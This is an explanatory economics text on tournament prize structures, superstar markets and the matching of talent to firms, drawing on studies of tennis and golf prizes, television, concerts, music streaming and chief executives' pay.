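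Under Rosen's assumptions, these prizes would make the stake at Wimbledon about 24 times as large in the final as in the first round, whereas constant effort would need no increase. Several changes would bring the model closer to real prizes. The steps between prizes have to rise all the way up if players value each extra pound less as they win more, or if the matches get more demanding. Organisers may also want the best tennis at the end, when most people are watching. We can't tell from the prizes alone which of these reasons matters most. Wimbledon's champion now takes about 15% of the singles money, compared with 19% under the Grand Slam formula in 1984, according to the figures Rosen collected.

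### One prize or several

When the purse is fixed, a large final prize leaves less money for everyone else. Whether one prize or several produces more effort depends on how hard each extra unit of effort is for the contestants and on the kind of luck they face. In 2001, Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied an all-pay contest where each contestant knows only their own ability. They found that a single prize produces the most total effort if each unit of effort is no harder than the last. If each unit is harder than the last, several prizes can produce more.

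*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies the role of luck in tournaments between equally able contestants who are indifferent to risk. In its model, the best design depends on the failure rate of luck, which is the chance that a contestant's luck is only just above some level, given that it has reached that level. If luck follows a normal distribution, the failure rate rises with the level of luck, so the best performances are fairly close together and a little more effort can easily change who comes first. The failure rate falls if luck follows a power law. The luckiest contestant is then usually far ahead of the next, so a little more effort will rarely change who wins but may still change who comes sixth.

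Based on their formula, the table compares giving a purse entirely to the winner among ten equal contestants with splitting the same purse equally among the top three or the top nine. It shows the gain from a little more effort under each design, relative to the gain with a single prize.

| Distribution of luck | One prize | Top three share | Top nine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
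| Exponential (constant failure rate) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.35 |

Under this power law, a large stroke of luck becomes four times as rare when its size doubles. Paying everyone except the last-place competitor then gives more than twice the incentive of a single prize. Drugov and Ryvkin suggest that this matters in finance and in the sale of creative products, where luck often has a heavy tail. In such fields, a single huge prize gives competitors surprisingly little reason to become slightly better.

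### Golf's prize list and golf scores

Golf tournaments award prize money to many finishers. The PGA Tour's *Purse breakdown* (2026) lists 90 prizes for the Valero Texas Open, from a purse of $9.8 million.

| Place | Prize | Share of purse | Gain over the place below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,764,000 | 18.00% | $695,800 |
| 2 | $1,068,200 | 10.90% | $392,000 |
| 3 | $676,200 | 6.90% | $196,000 |
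| 4 | $480,200 | 4.90% | $78,400 |
| 5 | $401,800 | 4.10% | $46,550 |
| 10 | $267,050 | 2.73% | $19,600 |
| 20 | $129,850 | 1.32% | $9,800 |
| 30 | $67,130 | 0.69% | $2,940 |
| 60 | $22,050 | 0.23% | $196 |

The prize schedule is convex in rank across all 90 places, meaning each step up adds at least as much prize money as the step below it. It has long stretches of equal steps, though, and every step below 54th place is $196. Players who tie equally split the combined prizes for the places they occupy, so two players tied for second get $872,200 each.

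First prize is 1.65 times second prize in Texas and twice second prize at Wimbledon. Both ratios are lower than under a rule from 1902, described by Lazear and Rosen, in which Francis Galton proposed paying the top two competitors in proportion to their expected margins over the third. If speed is normally distributed, the winner should get about three times as much as the runner-up under Galton's rule.

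Economists can use golf to test whether a larger prize spread brings more effort, because a golfer's score measures performance directly. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990) used results from the 1984 PGA Tour. The winner's share of the purse was 18% then too, with 10.8% for second and 6.8% for third. Because the shares were nearly fixed, a bigger purse meant a proportionally bigger spread between places. After allowing for the quality of the player and the field, the difficulty of the course and the weather, they found that an extra $100,000 in total prize money went with scores about 1.1 strokes lower over the tournament, mostly because of better play in the later rounds. They also found that players who had more to gain from moving up in the final round played that round better.

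An improvement of 1.1 strokes is only about 0.4% of a four-round score of around 280. But golfers often finish within a stroke of each other, so a player who improved that much alone could easily gain several places. When everyone improves together, the order stays roughly the same and the organiser gets better golf.

In *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990), the same two economists found similar effects on the 1987 European tour. But Melton (1999) reports that Jonathan Orszag applied their model to a different set of tournaments and found no significant effect of total prize money. One difficulty is that rich tournaments attract stronger players and may use harder courses, so the estimate depends on how well a researcher adjusts for those differences. The 1.1-stroke estimate is best taken as evidence that prizes can affect professionals' effort, though the size of the effect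 is still uncertain.

### Unequal players

When one player is better, both have less reason to try. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the gain from another unit of effort is the spread times the density *g*(gap), which is highest at a tie. If efficient effort would leave one of the two workers above 100 units ahead, and luck has a standard deviation of 100 units, the density is about 22% lower than at a tie. The employer then has to raise the spread from $35,400 to about $45,500 to get the same effort. The employer could instead give the weaker worker a head start. A head start of 100 units brings the efficient spread back to $35,400, and one of 50 units brings it to $37,700.

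Lazear and Rosen find that competition between employers would lead to a handicap of roughly half the skill gap. The stronger worker keeps some advantage because they add more to total output. Without handicaps, employers can't rely on workers to sort themselves into separate leagues, because weaker workers would expect to earn more in the strong league whatever effort they chose. This is one reason organisers require qualifications and past results.

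Elimination tournaments add to the stronger player's advantage. Rosen simulated a tournament with two strong and two weak players, in which a strong player beats a weak one two times in three if they try equally hard. When each semifinal pairs a strong player with a weak one, the strong player has more to gain from reaching the final and tries harder. The strong player's chance of winning the semifinal rises from 67% to 69% if winning the final adds as much prize money as winning the semifinal, and to 76% if it adds eight times as much. A more top-heavy prize list increases the effect of the skill gap because it discourages the weaker player.

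In the best-known test of this discouragement, the economist Jennifer Brown compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. According to her abstract, quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, higher-skill golfers took 0.8 more strokes on average when Woods played, while his presence did not seem to affect lower-skill golfers. The effect grew during Woods's winning streaks and disappeared during his slumps. Brown found no sign that his rivals were simply taking more risks.

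The effect is only about 0.3% of a tournament score. But according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a report on the published study, Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $48.4 million on the PGA Tour from 1999 to 2006, instead of $54.5 million, if the others had played as well as usual. By that estimate, about a ninth of his prize money came from other players' reduced effort.

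Other researchers dispute the finding. The Sports Economist's *Tiger in the House* argues that Brown did not adjust carefully enough for the difficulty of courses, which is a serious problem if Woods tended to choose hard ones. Woods's slumps help Brown's case, since the courses presumably did not become easier whenever he played badly. Jonathan Guryan, Kory Kroft and Matthew Notowidigdo used the tour's nearly random grouping of players and found no evidence that golfers in the same group as Woods played worse. That tests something slightly different, because if golfers lose heart when Woods will probably take first prize, it shouldn't matter whether they are in his group. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later re-examined Brown's evidence directly and found no reliable superstar effect.

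Laboratory results are mixed as well. Lynch (2005) describes experiments by Clive Bull and colleagues with economics students. In even contests the students' effort matched the theory, but in uneven ones the weaker players tried harder than the theory predicts. The argument that weaker players get discouraged looks sound, but the evidence that the effect is large among professionals is weak. Woods's extra $6 million depends on that effect.

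### A race with no organiser

Scientists compete to be first with a discovery, and nobody sets the prizes. Economists have often modelled these races as winner-take-all, meaning that whoever publishes first gets the whole reward. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Scooped!* (2025) tested this assumption in structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins.

Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit protein structures around the time they write up their results. The archive keeps each structure confidential until the team publishes or a time limit passes. If two teams deposited the same protein before either structure became public, they were racing, probably without knowing how close the other was. Hill and Stein treated the team whose structure became public first as the winner and compared what happened to the two projects afterwards.

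The losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and their work received about 20% fewer citations. First place therefore earned about 1.25 times as many citations as second, or 56% of the combined total, a smaller ratio than in Texas or at Wimbledon. Much of the citation gap came from the journals in which the papers appeared, which suggests that editors and reviewers strongly influence how much being first is worth. The effects on scientists' later careers were modest.

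The study covers only teams that had already deposited a structure, so it leaves out any that saw a rival's paper earlier and abandoned their projects. The full penalty for losing is therefore probably larger than these figures. The result may also depend on the field, since a second proof of a theorem may be worth less than a second structure of a protein, which is a useful check on the first.

Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who expected the loser of a race to suffer much more than losers do in the data. In Lazear and Rosen's model, competitors' effort depends on the gap they expect between the winner's and loser's rewards, so scientists may be racing as hard as if the prize were considerably larger than it is.

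## Superstar markets, where the best can serve everyone

In a tournament, an organiser decides how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. Nobody does this for singers, novelists or comedians, whose incomes depend on how many people buy from them and at what price, yet a few of them often collect most of the money. Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (American Economic Review, 1981). In his model, buyers find lesser talent (his word for skill) a poor substitute for greater talent, and sellers choose how many buyers to serve.

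### What buyers pay for quality

Rosen wrote that hearing a series of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". In his model this is because every performance, good or bad, uses up some of the listener's time. Suppose a performer of talent *q* gives each listener *q* units of quality, and the listener pays a price *p* plus time worth *t*. Competition pushes prices to the point where every performance offers the same quality for each dollar of full cost, *p* + *t*. If the going rate is *v* dollars for a unit of quality, then

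*p* = *v* × *q* − *t*

If *v* is $10 and *t* is $20, a performer of talent 4 can charge $20 and a performer of talent 5 can charge $30, so a 25% lead in talent brings a 50% higher price. A performer of talent 2 can't charge anything, because the performance is worth only as much as the listener's time.

### How many buyers to serve

A seller with *m* buyers earns *p* × *m* and pays *C*(*m*), the cost of serving them. Rosen's reward schedule, *R*(*q*), is the most a seller of talent *q* can earn after that cost by choosing *m* well. When the seller's talent rises a little, every existing buyer will pay more, so the gain from one more unit of talent is about

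*R*′(*q*) = *v* × *m*

The slope of the schedule is thus proportional to the number of buyers. More talented sellers charge higher prices and earn more on each sale, so they choose to serve more people. This makes the schedule convex, meaning that it gets steeper as talent rises.

Rosen began with sellers for whom each additional buyer costs more to serve than the last. Suppose the thousandth buyer costs $10 to serve, the two-thousandth costs $20, and so on in proportion, and that listeners place no value on their time. A performer of talent 4 charges $40, serves 4,000 people and keeps $80,000 after costs. A performer of talent 8 charges $80, serves 8,000 people and keeps $320,000. Net revenue grows with the square of talent, so a performer with twice the talent earns four times as much.

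How much more a seller with twice the talent earns depends on how fast costs rise with the number of buyers. If the total cost of serving *m* buyers grows as *m* to the power *k*, net revenue grows as talent to the power *k* / (*k* − 1).

| Power *k* at which total cost grows | Net revenue grows as talent to the power | Double the talent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times as much |
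| 1.5 | 3 | 8 times as much |
| 1.2 | 6 | 64 times as much |

When *k* is close to 1, each extra buyer costs hardly more to serve than the one before, so a slightly better seller serves many more buyers.

The other limit on a seller's size is crowding. Listeners at the back of a stadium hear less than listeners in a small hall, and a doctor who takes on too many patients has less time for each. Rosen worked through two examples in which double the talent earns eight and sixteen times as much. Simple formulas can reproduce both results. If quality falls by an amount proportional to the square root of the audience, a performer with twice the talent does best with four times the audience at twice the price, and so earns eight times as much. If quality falls by an amount proportional to the cube root, the same performer does best with eight times the audience at twice the price, and so earns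 sixteen times as much. Better performers can fill larger halls because their shows are still worth the ticket price after crowding lowers the quality.

### When one seller can serve the whole market

Economists call consumption joint when an extra buyer costs nothing to serve and takes nothing away from the other buyers. Recorded songs and software come close to this. The best seller can then serve the whole market. In Rosen's model, whether that seller also becomes enormously rich depends on how good the second-best seller is.

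A sole seller earns no rent if someone almost equally good is waiting to enter the market. Any price noticeably above cost would let the runner-up offer a product that buyers like nearly as much for slightly less. The leader makes every sale but earns no more than they could in another activity. This result depends on the runner-up being able to start selling quickly. If a rival needs a year to record and promote an album, the leader can charge more for that year.

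If the best seller leads by a finite gap, buyers will pay extra for the difference and no more. The leader's total rent is then

rent = number of units sold × value of the gap per unit

In a market of 100 million units where buyers value the best product at ten cents more than the next best, its seller can charge ten cents above cost on each unit and earn a rent of $10 million.

| Value of the gap per unit | Rent on 1 million units | Rent on 100 million units | Rent on 1 billion units |
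|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 cent | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10 cents | $100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 20 cents | $200,000 | $20 million | $200 million |

Ten cents is a tiny difference to any one buyer but is worth $10 million to the seller, so a small skill gap produces a large reward. The reward is linear in the gap, however, so doubling the gap doubles the rent. The slope is still *v* × *m*, as it was for the performer with rising costs, except that *m* is now the whole market and can't grow any further.

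A competitor who improves while the others stand still therefore earns nothing until passing the best rival, and after that every unit of improvement earns the same large amount. If the runner-up closed half of the ten-cent gap, the leader would lose $5 million and the runner-up would still earn nothing.

Revenue is a poor guide to rent in such a market. If packaging and delivery cost $5 a unit, the leader sells 100 million units at $5.10 and takes in $510 million, all of the market's revenue, but less than 2% of it is rent. The formula also depends on every buyer valuing the gap at ten cents. If some would pay a dollar more for the better product and others nothing extra, a seller who charges one price can't collect the full value of the gap.

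As Perri (2012) recounts in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, the economist Moshe Adler made a similar argument in 2006. If average cost falls as output grows, sellers of similar quality push the price down towards the runner-up's average cost. One seller may end up with nearly all the sales but little profit. Perri sees this as a problem for the usual account of superstars, because a small quality gap brings little profit and a large gap means the leader faces little competition.

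### The arrival of television

The extra income from a small gain in skill is proportional to the size of the seller's audience, so any technology that lets sellers reach more people should raise top incomes. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, thought singers were unlikely to earn much more than the £10,000 that Elizabeth Billington was said to have made in one season around 1800, because a human voice reaches only so many people, a limit that broadcasting later removed.

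Koenig used the spread of American television to test what happens next. Before videotape, stations had to film most shows live near their own antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimated that a station nearly tripled top entertainers' audiences. The government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places got stations first, so a launch didn't depend on how well local entertainers were already doing. Koenig used the censuses of 1940 to 1970 to track actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, and compared changes in places that gained a station with changes elsewhere.

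One local television station doubled the share of entertainers earning enough to be in the top 1% of all American earners, from 4% to 8%. The number earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about 50%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The gain was smaller still between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Television reduced the number of entertainers between the 25th and 90th percentiles, while the share on low pay grew. In areas that could receive a signal, total employment of entertainers fell by about 13%, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 25%.

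Koenig's checks suggest that these results came from television and not from places that were booming anyway. In 1948 regulators discovered an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers' pay did not change in places that were next in line and missed out. In places that did get stations, the pay of doctors, engineers and managers did not rise similarly. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could show recordings made elsewhere, and by 1970 the difference between places with and without early stations had disappeared.

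Korla Pandit's career followed the same course. Pandit was an organist who pretended to be Indian and performed in a jewelled turban on a Los Angeles television station several times a week. Readers of the local TV guide voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition. He tried for a national career, failed, and by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings. His skill presumably hadn't changed much, but he now had to compete with entertainers from the whole country.

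Television seems to have mostly rewarded people who were already high earners, rather than a different kind of talent. Koenig traced later television stars back to their 1940 census records and found that about 60% were already in the top tenth of earners and fewer than 5% were in the bottom tenth. Migration accounts for at most a quarter of the effect, by his estimates.

This is the best evidence that larger audiences concentrate income at the top. It doesn't show how small the skill gaps were, because Koenig didn't measure talent. His model also matches each entertainer with one theatre, so the study doesn't test Rosen's case of a single seller. And because the census recorded very high wages only as above a limit, he couldn't see how the gains were divided within the top 1%.

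### Concert revenue

The data on live music cover a longer period. *The Economics of the International Live Music Business* (Krueger, 2018) uses box-office reports that the trade magazine Pollstar collected on about 821,000 performances from 1981 to 2017. The table shows how artists shared worldwide ticket revenue.

| Artists, ranked by revenue | Share in 1987 | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 40% | 60% |
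| Next 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Bottom 95% | 25% | 15% |

The top 1% of artists increased their share by 20 percentage points, half of it from the bottom 95% and half from the 4% in between. Entertainers' gains after the arrival of television also faded quickly below the top 1%. Some of the increase may be due to changes in the data. Pollstar's coverage outside North America improved after 1996, and if this added many small acts, the top 1% would include more artists and take a larger share even if the market had not changed.

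Ticket revenue also greatly exceeds economic rent, because much of it covers touring costs and fees. Krueger estimated that these costs and fees made up 20% of American music revenue in 2017, while artists' concert earnings made up 13%.

In his earlier article, *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005), Krueger examined whether the concentration came from a steeper reward for talent. He measured star quality by the millimetres of print each artist received in *The Rolling Stone Encyclopedia of Rock & Roll*. The extra revenue associated with more print did grow over time, but not when ticket prices started to soar in the late 1990s. He tentatively attributed most of that surge to file sharing. Bands had kept tickets cheap partly because concerts helped to sell albums, and they had less reason to do so once fans could copy the music for free. If he is right, some of the change in concert revenue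 came from how bands set prices rather than from anything in Rosen's model.

The economist William Hamlen had used a more direct measure of talent in 1991, the harmonic content of singers' voices. Among the 107 singers he studied, one who scored 10% higher sold only about 1.4% more records. Rosen's model predicts a response of more than 10%, so Hamlen rejected it. Krueger objected that another scale for voice quality could give a response above 10%, and that a singer's appeal depends on more than voice. Skill can be ranked but has no natural unit, so the first objection applies equally to millimetres of print. Neither test settles whether small gaps in musical talent produce large gaps in income.

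### Convex earnings without poor substitutes

Joint consumption fits concerts poorly, because a band has to give each show in person and a larger crowd gets a worse view. Perri saw this as a reason to look for another explanation. In his view, convex earnings can arise in an ordinary competitive market if a few sellers are much better than the rest, even when buyers find lesser talent a good substitute and no seller can serve everyone.

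In Perri's model, quality levels are perfect substitutes. A buyer is equally happy with one unit of quality 5 and five units of quality 1, so a unit of quality 5 must cost five times as much as a unit of quality 1. Anyone can enter at the lowest quality, which keeps the price there down to average cost. The better sellers, whom Perri calls stars, are scarce, and nobody can train to become one. Each seller takes the market price as given and expands until one more unit costs as much to produce as it sells for.

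One of his numerical examples has five stars of quality 5 and 75 ordinary sellers of quality 1.

| | Each star | Each ordinary seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 | $1 |
| Units sold | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Revenue | $12.50 | $0.50 |
| Profit | $6 | $0 |

The stars are 6.25% of the sellers and make 25% of the sales, but they take 62.5% of the revenue. In the American concert market of 1982, the top 5% of artists took a similar share, 62%. A star is five times as good as an ordinary seller but earns 25 times the revenue, because a star sells five times as many units at five times the price.

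Perri's argument seems to contradict Koenig, who told the American Economic Association, in *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), that superstar effects don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. Koenig is right if everyone sells the same amount, because somebody twice as good then earns twice as much. But in Perri's model better sellers also sell more, which is enough to make revenue grow with the square of quality. Rosen's first case, with the listener's time left out, works the same way, and Perri acknowledges that Rosen briefly considered something similar. So Perri's objection holds against the common summary that convex earnings require imperfect substitution, but it is weaker against Rosen's own model.

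In Perri's model, large rewards require large skill gaps, so it drops the part of the superstar story in which a tiny lead brings a fortune. In his example, a seller who is 1% better than the ordinary ones has about 2% more revenue and makes a profit of half a cent on sales of 51 cents. In the terms used for prize schedules, rewards in his market are convex but not steep near the bottom, while rewards in Rosen's single-seller market are very steep but linear once somebody leads.

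The convexity in Perri's model also depends on costs. If a better product costs more to make, revenue rises less sharply with quality. In the version where variable cost grows with the square of output and with quality to the power *e*, revenue grows with quality to the power 2 − *e*. Revenue is then convex in quality when *e* is below 1, linear when *e* is 1, and concave when *e* is between 1 and 2.

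Some markets look more like his model than like recorded music. Perri cites figures from Robert Frank and Philip Cook on American dentists, who treat one patient at a time. Between 1979 and 1989, the number earning more than $120,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, rose by 78%, while the total number of dentists fell slightly. One proposed explanation is that growing demand for cosmetic work widened the gap between what patients would pay the best dentists and what they would pay the rest. Best-selling novels are closer to joint consumption, and their market is far more concentrated. According to Perri, four authors (Tom Clancy, Michael Crichton, John Grisham and Stephen King) made 70% of American fiction sales in 1994.

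### Streaming, the nearest case to joint consumption

A streaming service can play a song for one more listener at almost no cost, and most subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever they choose, so this is where we would most expect one seller to serve a whole market. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million audio tracks. Of these, 88% had no more than 1,000 streams in the year and almost half had ten or fewer, while 29 tracks passed one billion.

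About 554,000 tracks, or 0.2% of the total, had at least a million streams each, and together they took at least two thirds of the 5.1 trillion streams worldwide. (Tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams made up 49.4%, and counting each track in the higher tiers at its tier's minimum adds at least another 19 points.) In a smaller sample of songs, *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024) found that the top tenth took about 76.5% of streams. These shares are hard to compare across studies because they depend heavily on how many nearly unheard tracks a researcher includes.

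No song comes close to serving everyone, though. The most-streamed song in the United States in 2025, Alex Warren's "Ordinary", had 746.8 million audio streams out of about 1.4 trillion, or roughly one in 1,900. Listeners have different tastes and tire of repetition, whereas Rosen's single seller appears only when buyers agree on who is best and want nothing else. Hundreds of thousands of songs can therefore share most of the market, even though any one of them could reach every subscriber.

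Payments follow a similar pattern. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025 and published how much artists at several ranks generated (Spotify, 2026). Labels and distributors take a share before the artist does, so these amounts are not the artists' personal incomes.

| Rank among artists on Spotify | Royalties generated in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 80th | about $10 million |
| 1,500th | about $1 million |
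| 13,800th | about $100,000 |
| 100,000th | about $7,300 |

Nearer the top, a tenfold improvement in rank adds far more dollars but multiplies royalties by less. It multiplies the royalties an artist generates by about 21 between the 100,000th and 13,800th places, by about 11 between the 13,800th and 1,500th, and by about 6 between the 1,500th and the 80th.

Whether streaming income is becoming more concentrated is disputed. *Louder & Clearer 2026*, by Infinite Catalog, a company that handles royalties for independent labels, estimates that the share of Spotify's payments going to artists who generate at least $1 million rose by 3.52 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, despite falling somewhat in the last year. Spotify prefers to compare royalty growth at different ranks. Music Business Worldwide reported that royalties at the 100,000th rank grew about twentyfold between 2015 and 2025,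 three times as fast as at the 10th.

Both measures are misleading. Infinite Catalog uses fixed dollar thresholds, but the total grew by about $2 billion. If every artist's royalties had risen by the same 22%, anyone who generated $820,000 in 2022 would have crossed the million-dollar line by 2025, and the top group's share would have risen with no change in concentration. Spotify uses fixed ranks, but the number of artists grew, so the 100,000th artist is now in a higher percentile than in 2015. A fair test would track the share going to a fixed percentage of artists, as Krueger did for concerts.

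## Matching the best people to the largest firms

A streaming service can play one song to millions of people at once, but most chief executives run only one company, so the best manager can't serve the whole market. Assignment models, which match people of different talent one to one with positions of different size, explain how a slightly better manager can still earn far more.

### Why the largest firm gets the best manager

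Terviö (2008) applied this idea to chief executives in *The Difference That CEOs Make*. In his model, a manager adds more value at a larger firm.

Suppose three firms worth $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion each need a chief executive. The weakest of three managers adds nothing to a firm's value, the second adds 0.01% and the best adds 0.02%. If the best manager runs the largest firm and the second runs the middle one, they add $8 million and $2 million. If they swap, they add $4 million each, so the total falls from $10 million to $8 million. The largest firm can outbid the middle one for the best manager, because the extra 0.01% is worth $4 million to the largest firm and $2 million to the middle one.

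Suppose the weakest manager earns $1 million, which is what another job would pay. The second manager's lead of 0.01% is worth $1 million to the smallest firm and $2 million to the middle firm, so the second manager earns between $2 million and $3 million. The best manager's lead over the second is worth $2 million to the middle firm and $4 million to the largest, so the best manager earns between $2 million and $4 million more than the second. The two talent gaps are equal, but the upper one adds more to pay because larger firms compete over it, so pay is convex in talent.

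With three firms, bargaining decides where pay falls within each range, but the ranges shrink to almost nothing when there are hundreds of closely spaced firms and managers. Autor explains in his lectures that each manager's pay then depends only on the managers and firms lower in the ranking, because the next firm down would otherwise hire that manager.

### A formula for pay at every rank

In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Gabaix and Landier (2008) express this reasoning as a formula. They rank firms by size and managers by talent. *S*(*n*) is the size of the *n*th largest firm, and *T*(*n*) is the talent of the *n*th best manager. A firm of size *S* that hires a manager of talent *T* gains *C* × *S*^*γ* × *T*. *C* measures how much talent matters to a firm's value, and *γ* measures how its effect grows with size. If *γ* is 1, the same manager adds twice as many dollars at a firm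 twice as large. If large firms are harder to change, *γ* is less than 1.

A firm should hire a better manager as long as the extra value exceeds the extra pay. In equilibrium the two are equal at the margin, so pay *w*(*n*) changes from one rank to the next by

*w*′(*n*) = *C* × *S*(*n*)^*γ* × *T*′(*n*)

The last term is the talent spacing, or the difference in talent between neighbours in the ranking. Both *w*′ and *T*′ are negative because a higher *n* means a weaker manager. Dividing *w*′ by *T*′ gives the pay for an extra unit of talent, *C* × *S*(*n*)^*γ*, which is higher at a larger firm, just as a singer's extra talent earns more when there are more buyers.

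Firm sizes are easy to observe, and among the largest companies they roughly follow Zipf's law, so the tenth largest is about a tenth the size of the largest. Talent is much harder to observe, and the formula depends on differences in talent among people who are all exceptionally good.

For this, Gabaix and Landier used extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in large samples. Neighbours in a ranking are far apart where few people have that level of talent and close together where many do. For nearly every distribution that economists use, the gaps near the top approximately follow

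*T*′(*n*) = −*B* × *n*^(*β* − 1)

*B* sets the overall size of the gaps, and *β* sets how they change with rank. If talent is spread uniformly, *β* is 1 and the gaps are equal. If talent follows a normal distribution, *β* is 0 and the gap roughly halves each time the rank number doubles. Only the top of the distribution matters, because the chief executives of the largest 1,000 firms come from a population of millions.

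The theory gives the form of the gaps, but the value of *β* has to come from data on pay. If *γ* is 1 and firm sizes follow Zipf's law, the two formulas together make pay proportional to *n*^−(1 − *β*). Researchers have long found that pay rises with roughly the cube root of firm size, so a firm eight times as large pays about twice as much. That implies a *β* of about 2/3. In a follow-up study, *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat concede that there is no "intrinsic" reason to expect this value.

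### A talent gap of 0.016%

In 2004 the median pay among the 500 best-paid American chief executives was $8.34 million, and the 250th largest firm was worth $25 billion, counting both debt and equity. Gabaix and Landier used these two figures to work out how much that firm would gain if it could replace manager number 250 with number one at no extra salary. With their values for *β* and *γ*, the gain is

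½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million / $25 billion = 0.016%

That is about $4 million at a $25 billion firm and about $80 million at a $500 billion firm. Yet number one earns 6.3 times (250^(1/3)) as much as number 250. The table shows the same calculation for other ranks.

| Manager's rank | Pay | Talent gap to number one | Cost of the gap at a $25 billion firm | Cost of the gap at a $500 billion firm |
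|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52.5 million | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $24.4 million | 0.0015% | $0.4 million | $8 million |
| 50 | $14.3 million | 0.005% | $1.3 million | $26 million |
| 100 | $11.3 million | 0.009% | $2.2 million | $43 million |
| 250 | $8.3 million | 0.016% | $4.1 million | $81 million |
| 500 | $6.6 million | 0.026% | $6.5 million | $130 million |

Each firm does best with the manager for whom pay plus the cost of the gap is lowest. Of the managers listed, that is number 250 for the $25 billion firm, at a total of about $12 million, and number 10 for the $500 billion firm, at a total of about $32 million. The smaller firm would pay $44 million more for number one and gain only $4 million in value.

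The figure for number one is the least reliable in the table. If Zipf's law held exactly, the largest firm would have been worth $6.25 trillion, more than any company was worth in 2004.

Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% from pay and firm size rather than measuring it directly. They assumed that firms compete freely for managers and pay them what they are worth. If every board paid twice what its manager was worth, the formula would give a talent gap twice as large as the true one. The small gap therefore can't show that chief executives deserve their pay, because the calculation assumes that they do. The figure also reflects talent as the market perceives it from past performance, and Gabaix and Landier think the true differences are larger.

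Terviö inferred talent in a similar way. He concluded that chief executives' pay varies mostly because their firms differ, and that differences in ability are small. Gabaix and Landier report that in an earlier version of his paper, he estimated that the best manager would create about $10 million more value at the 500th largest firm than the 1,000th best manager would.

### Does pay follow firm size?

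Under the formula, if only one firm grows eightfold, it can hire a somewhat better manager from a rival, and its manager's pay doubles. If every firm grows eightfold, they compete for the same managers, and pay rises eightfold at all of them.

Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest American firms and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold after inflation. Gabaix and Landier attribute the whole rise in pay to the rise in firm value. But the firms' earnings rose only about 2.5-fold, and the rest of the increase in firm value came from higher valuations of those earnings. They acknowledge that firm size explains only about half of the rise in pay if a manager's effect depends on earnings instead of market value.

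The financial crisis allowed a sharper test, because firm values fell and then recovered.

| Period | Value of the 500 largest firms (debt and equity) | Value of equity alone | Chief executives' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2009 | −17% | −38% | −28% |
| 2009 to 2011 | +19% | +27% | +22% |

Gabaix and colleagues see this as strong support for the theory. Some firms grant the same number of stock options every year, which would tie pay to share prices automatically, but excluding apparent cases of this barely changed their estimates.

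The theory explains pay much less well before the 1970s. *Executive Compensation* (Frydman and Saks, 2010) tracks the pay of the three highest-paid officers at 101 large American firms from 1936 to 2005. Median pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 0.8% a year from 1950 to 1975, although firms grew considerably. It rose 4.4-fold from 1980 to 2000. Frydman and Saks suspect that pay later matched firm value mostly because both happened to be rising.

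Pay and firm value fell together and then recovered together after 2007. A shared upward trend can't explain this, so the objection that the two merely rose over the same period looks weaker than it did. The decades when pay stayed flat remain a problem for the theory. Gabaix and Landier suggest that more people may have acquired managerial skills, that unions or social norms may have held pay down, or that firms trained their own managers and didn't compete for outsiders. They don't test these explanations. The follow-up study cites work by Steven Kaplan, who found a stable ratio of pay to firms' equity value from 1960 onwards, which would shorten the period the theory doesn't fit.

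### Captured boards and pay for luck

In their 2004 book *Pay Without Performance*, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that chief executives largely control the boards that set their pay. In their view, managers take as much as they can without provoking shareholders' outrage, and stock options help hide how much they take.

Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this explanation implies that the average chief executive now takes about 80% of their pay from shareholders without earning it, which they find implausible. They also found that firms scoring two standard deviations worse on an index of shareholders' rights, a large difference, paid their chief executives only about 11% more. Frydman and Saks add that pay was lower in the middle of the twentieth century, when oversight of managers was probably weaker.

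However, Gabaix and Landier also calculate that if a tenth of firms decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay doubles at every firm, because the others have to compete for the same people. Well-run firms would then overpay too, so comparing them with badly run firms would miss most of the effect. Because a competitive market can spread the mistakes of a few boards, evidence of competition doesn't rule out captured boards. The crisis doesn't settle the question either, since shareholders may be less willing to accept generous pay when share prices have fallen.

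Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan raised a related objection in 2001. They found that chief executives earn more when their firms do well for reasons outside their control, such as a rise in the price of oil, and that this effect is stronger where shareholders' oversight is weak. Defenders of the talent market answer that a manager's skill is worth more when the firm is worth more, even if the firm's value rose by luck.

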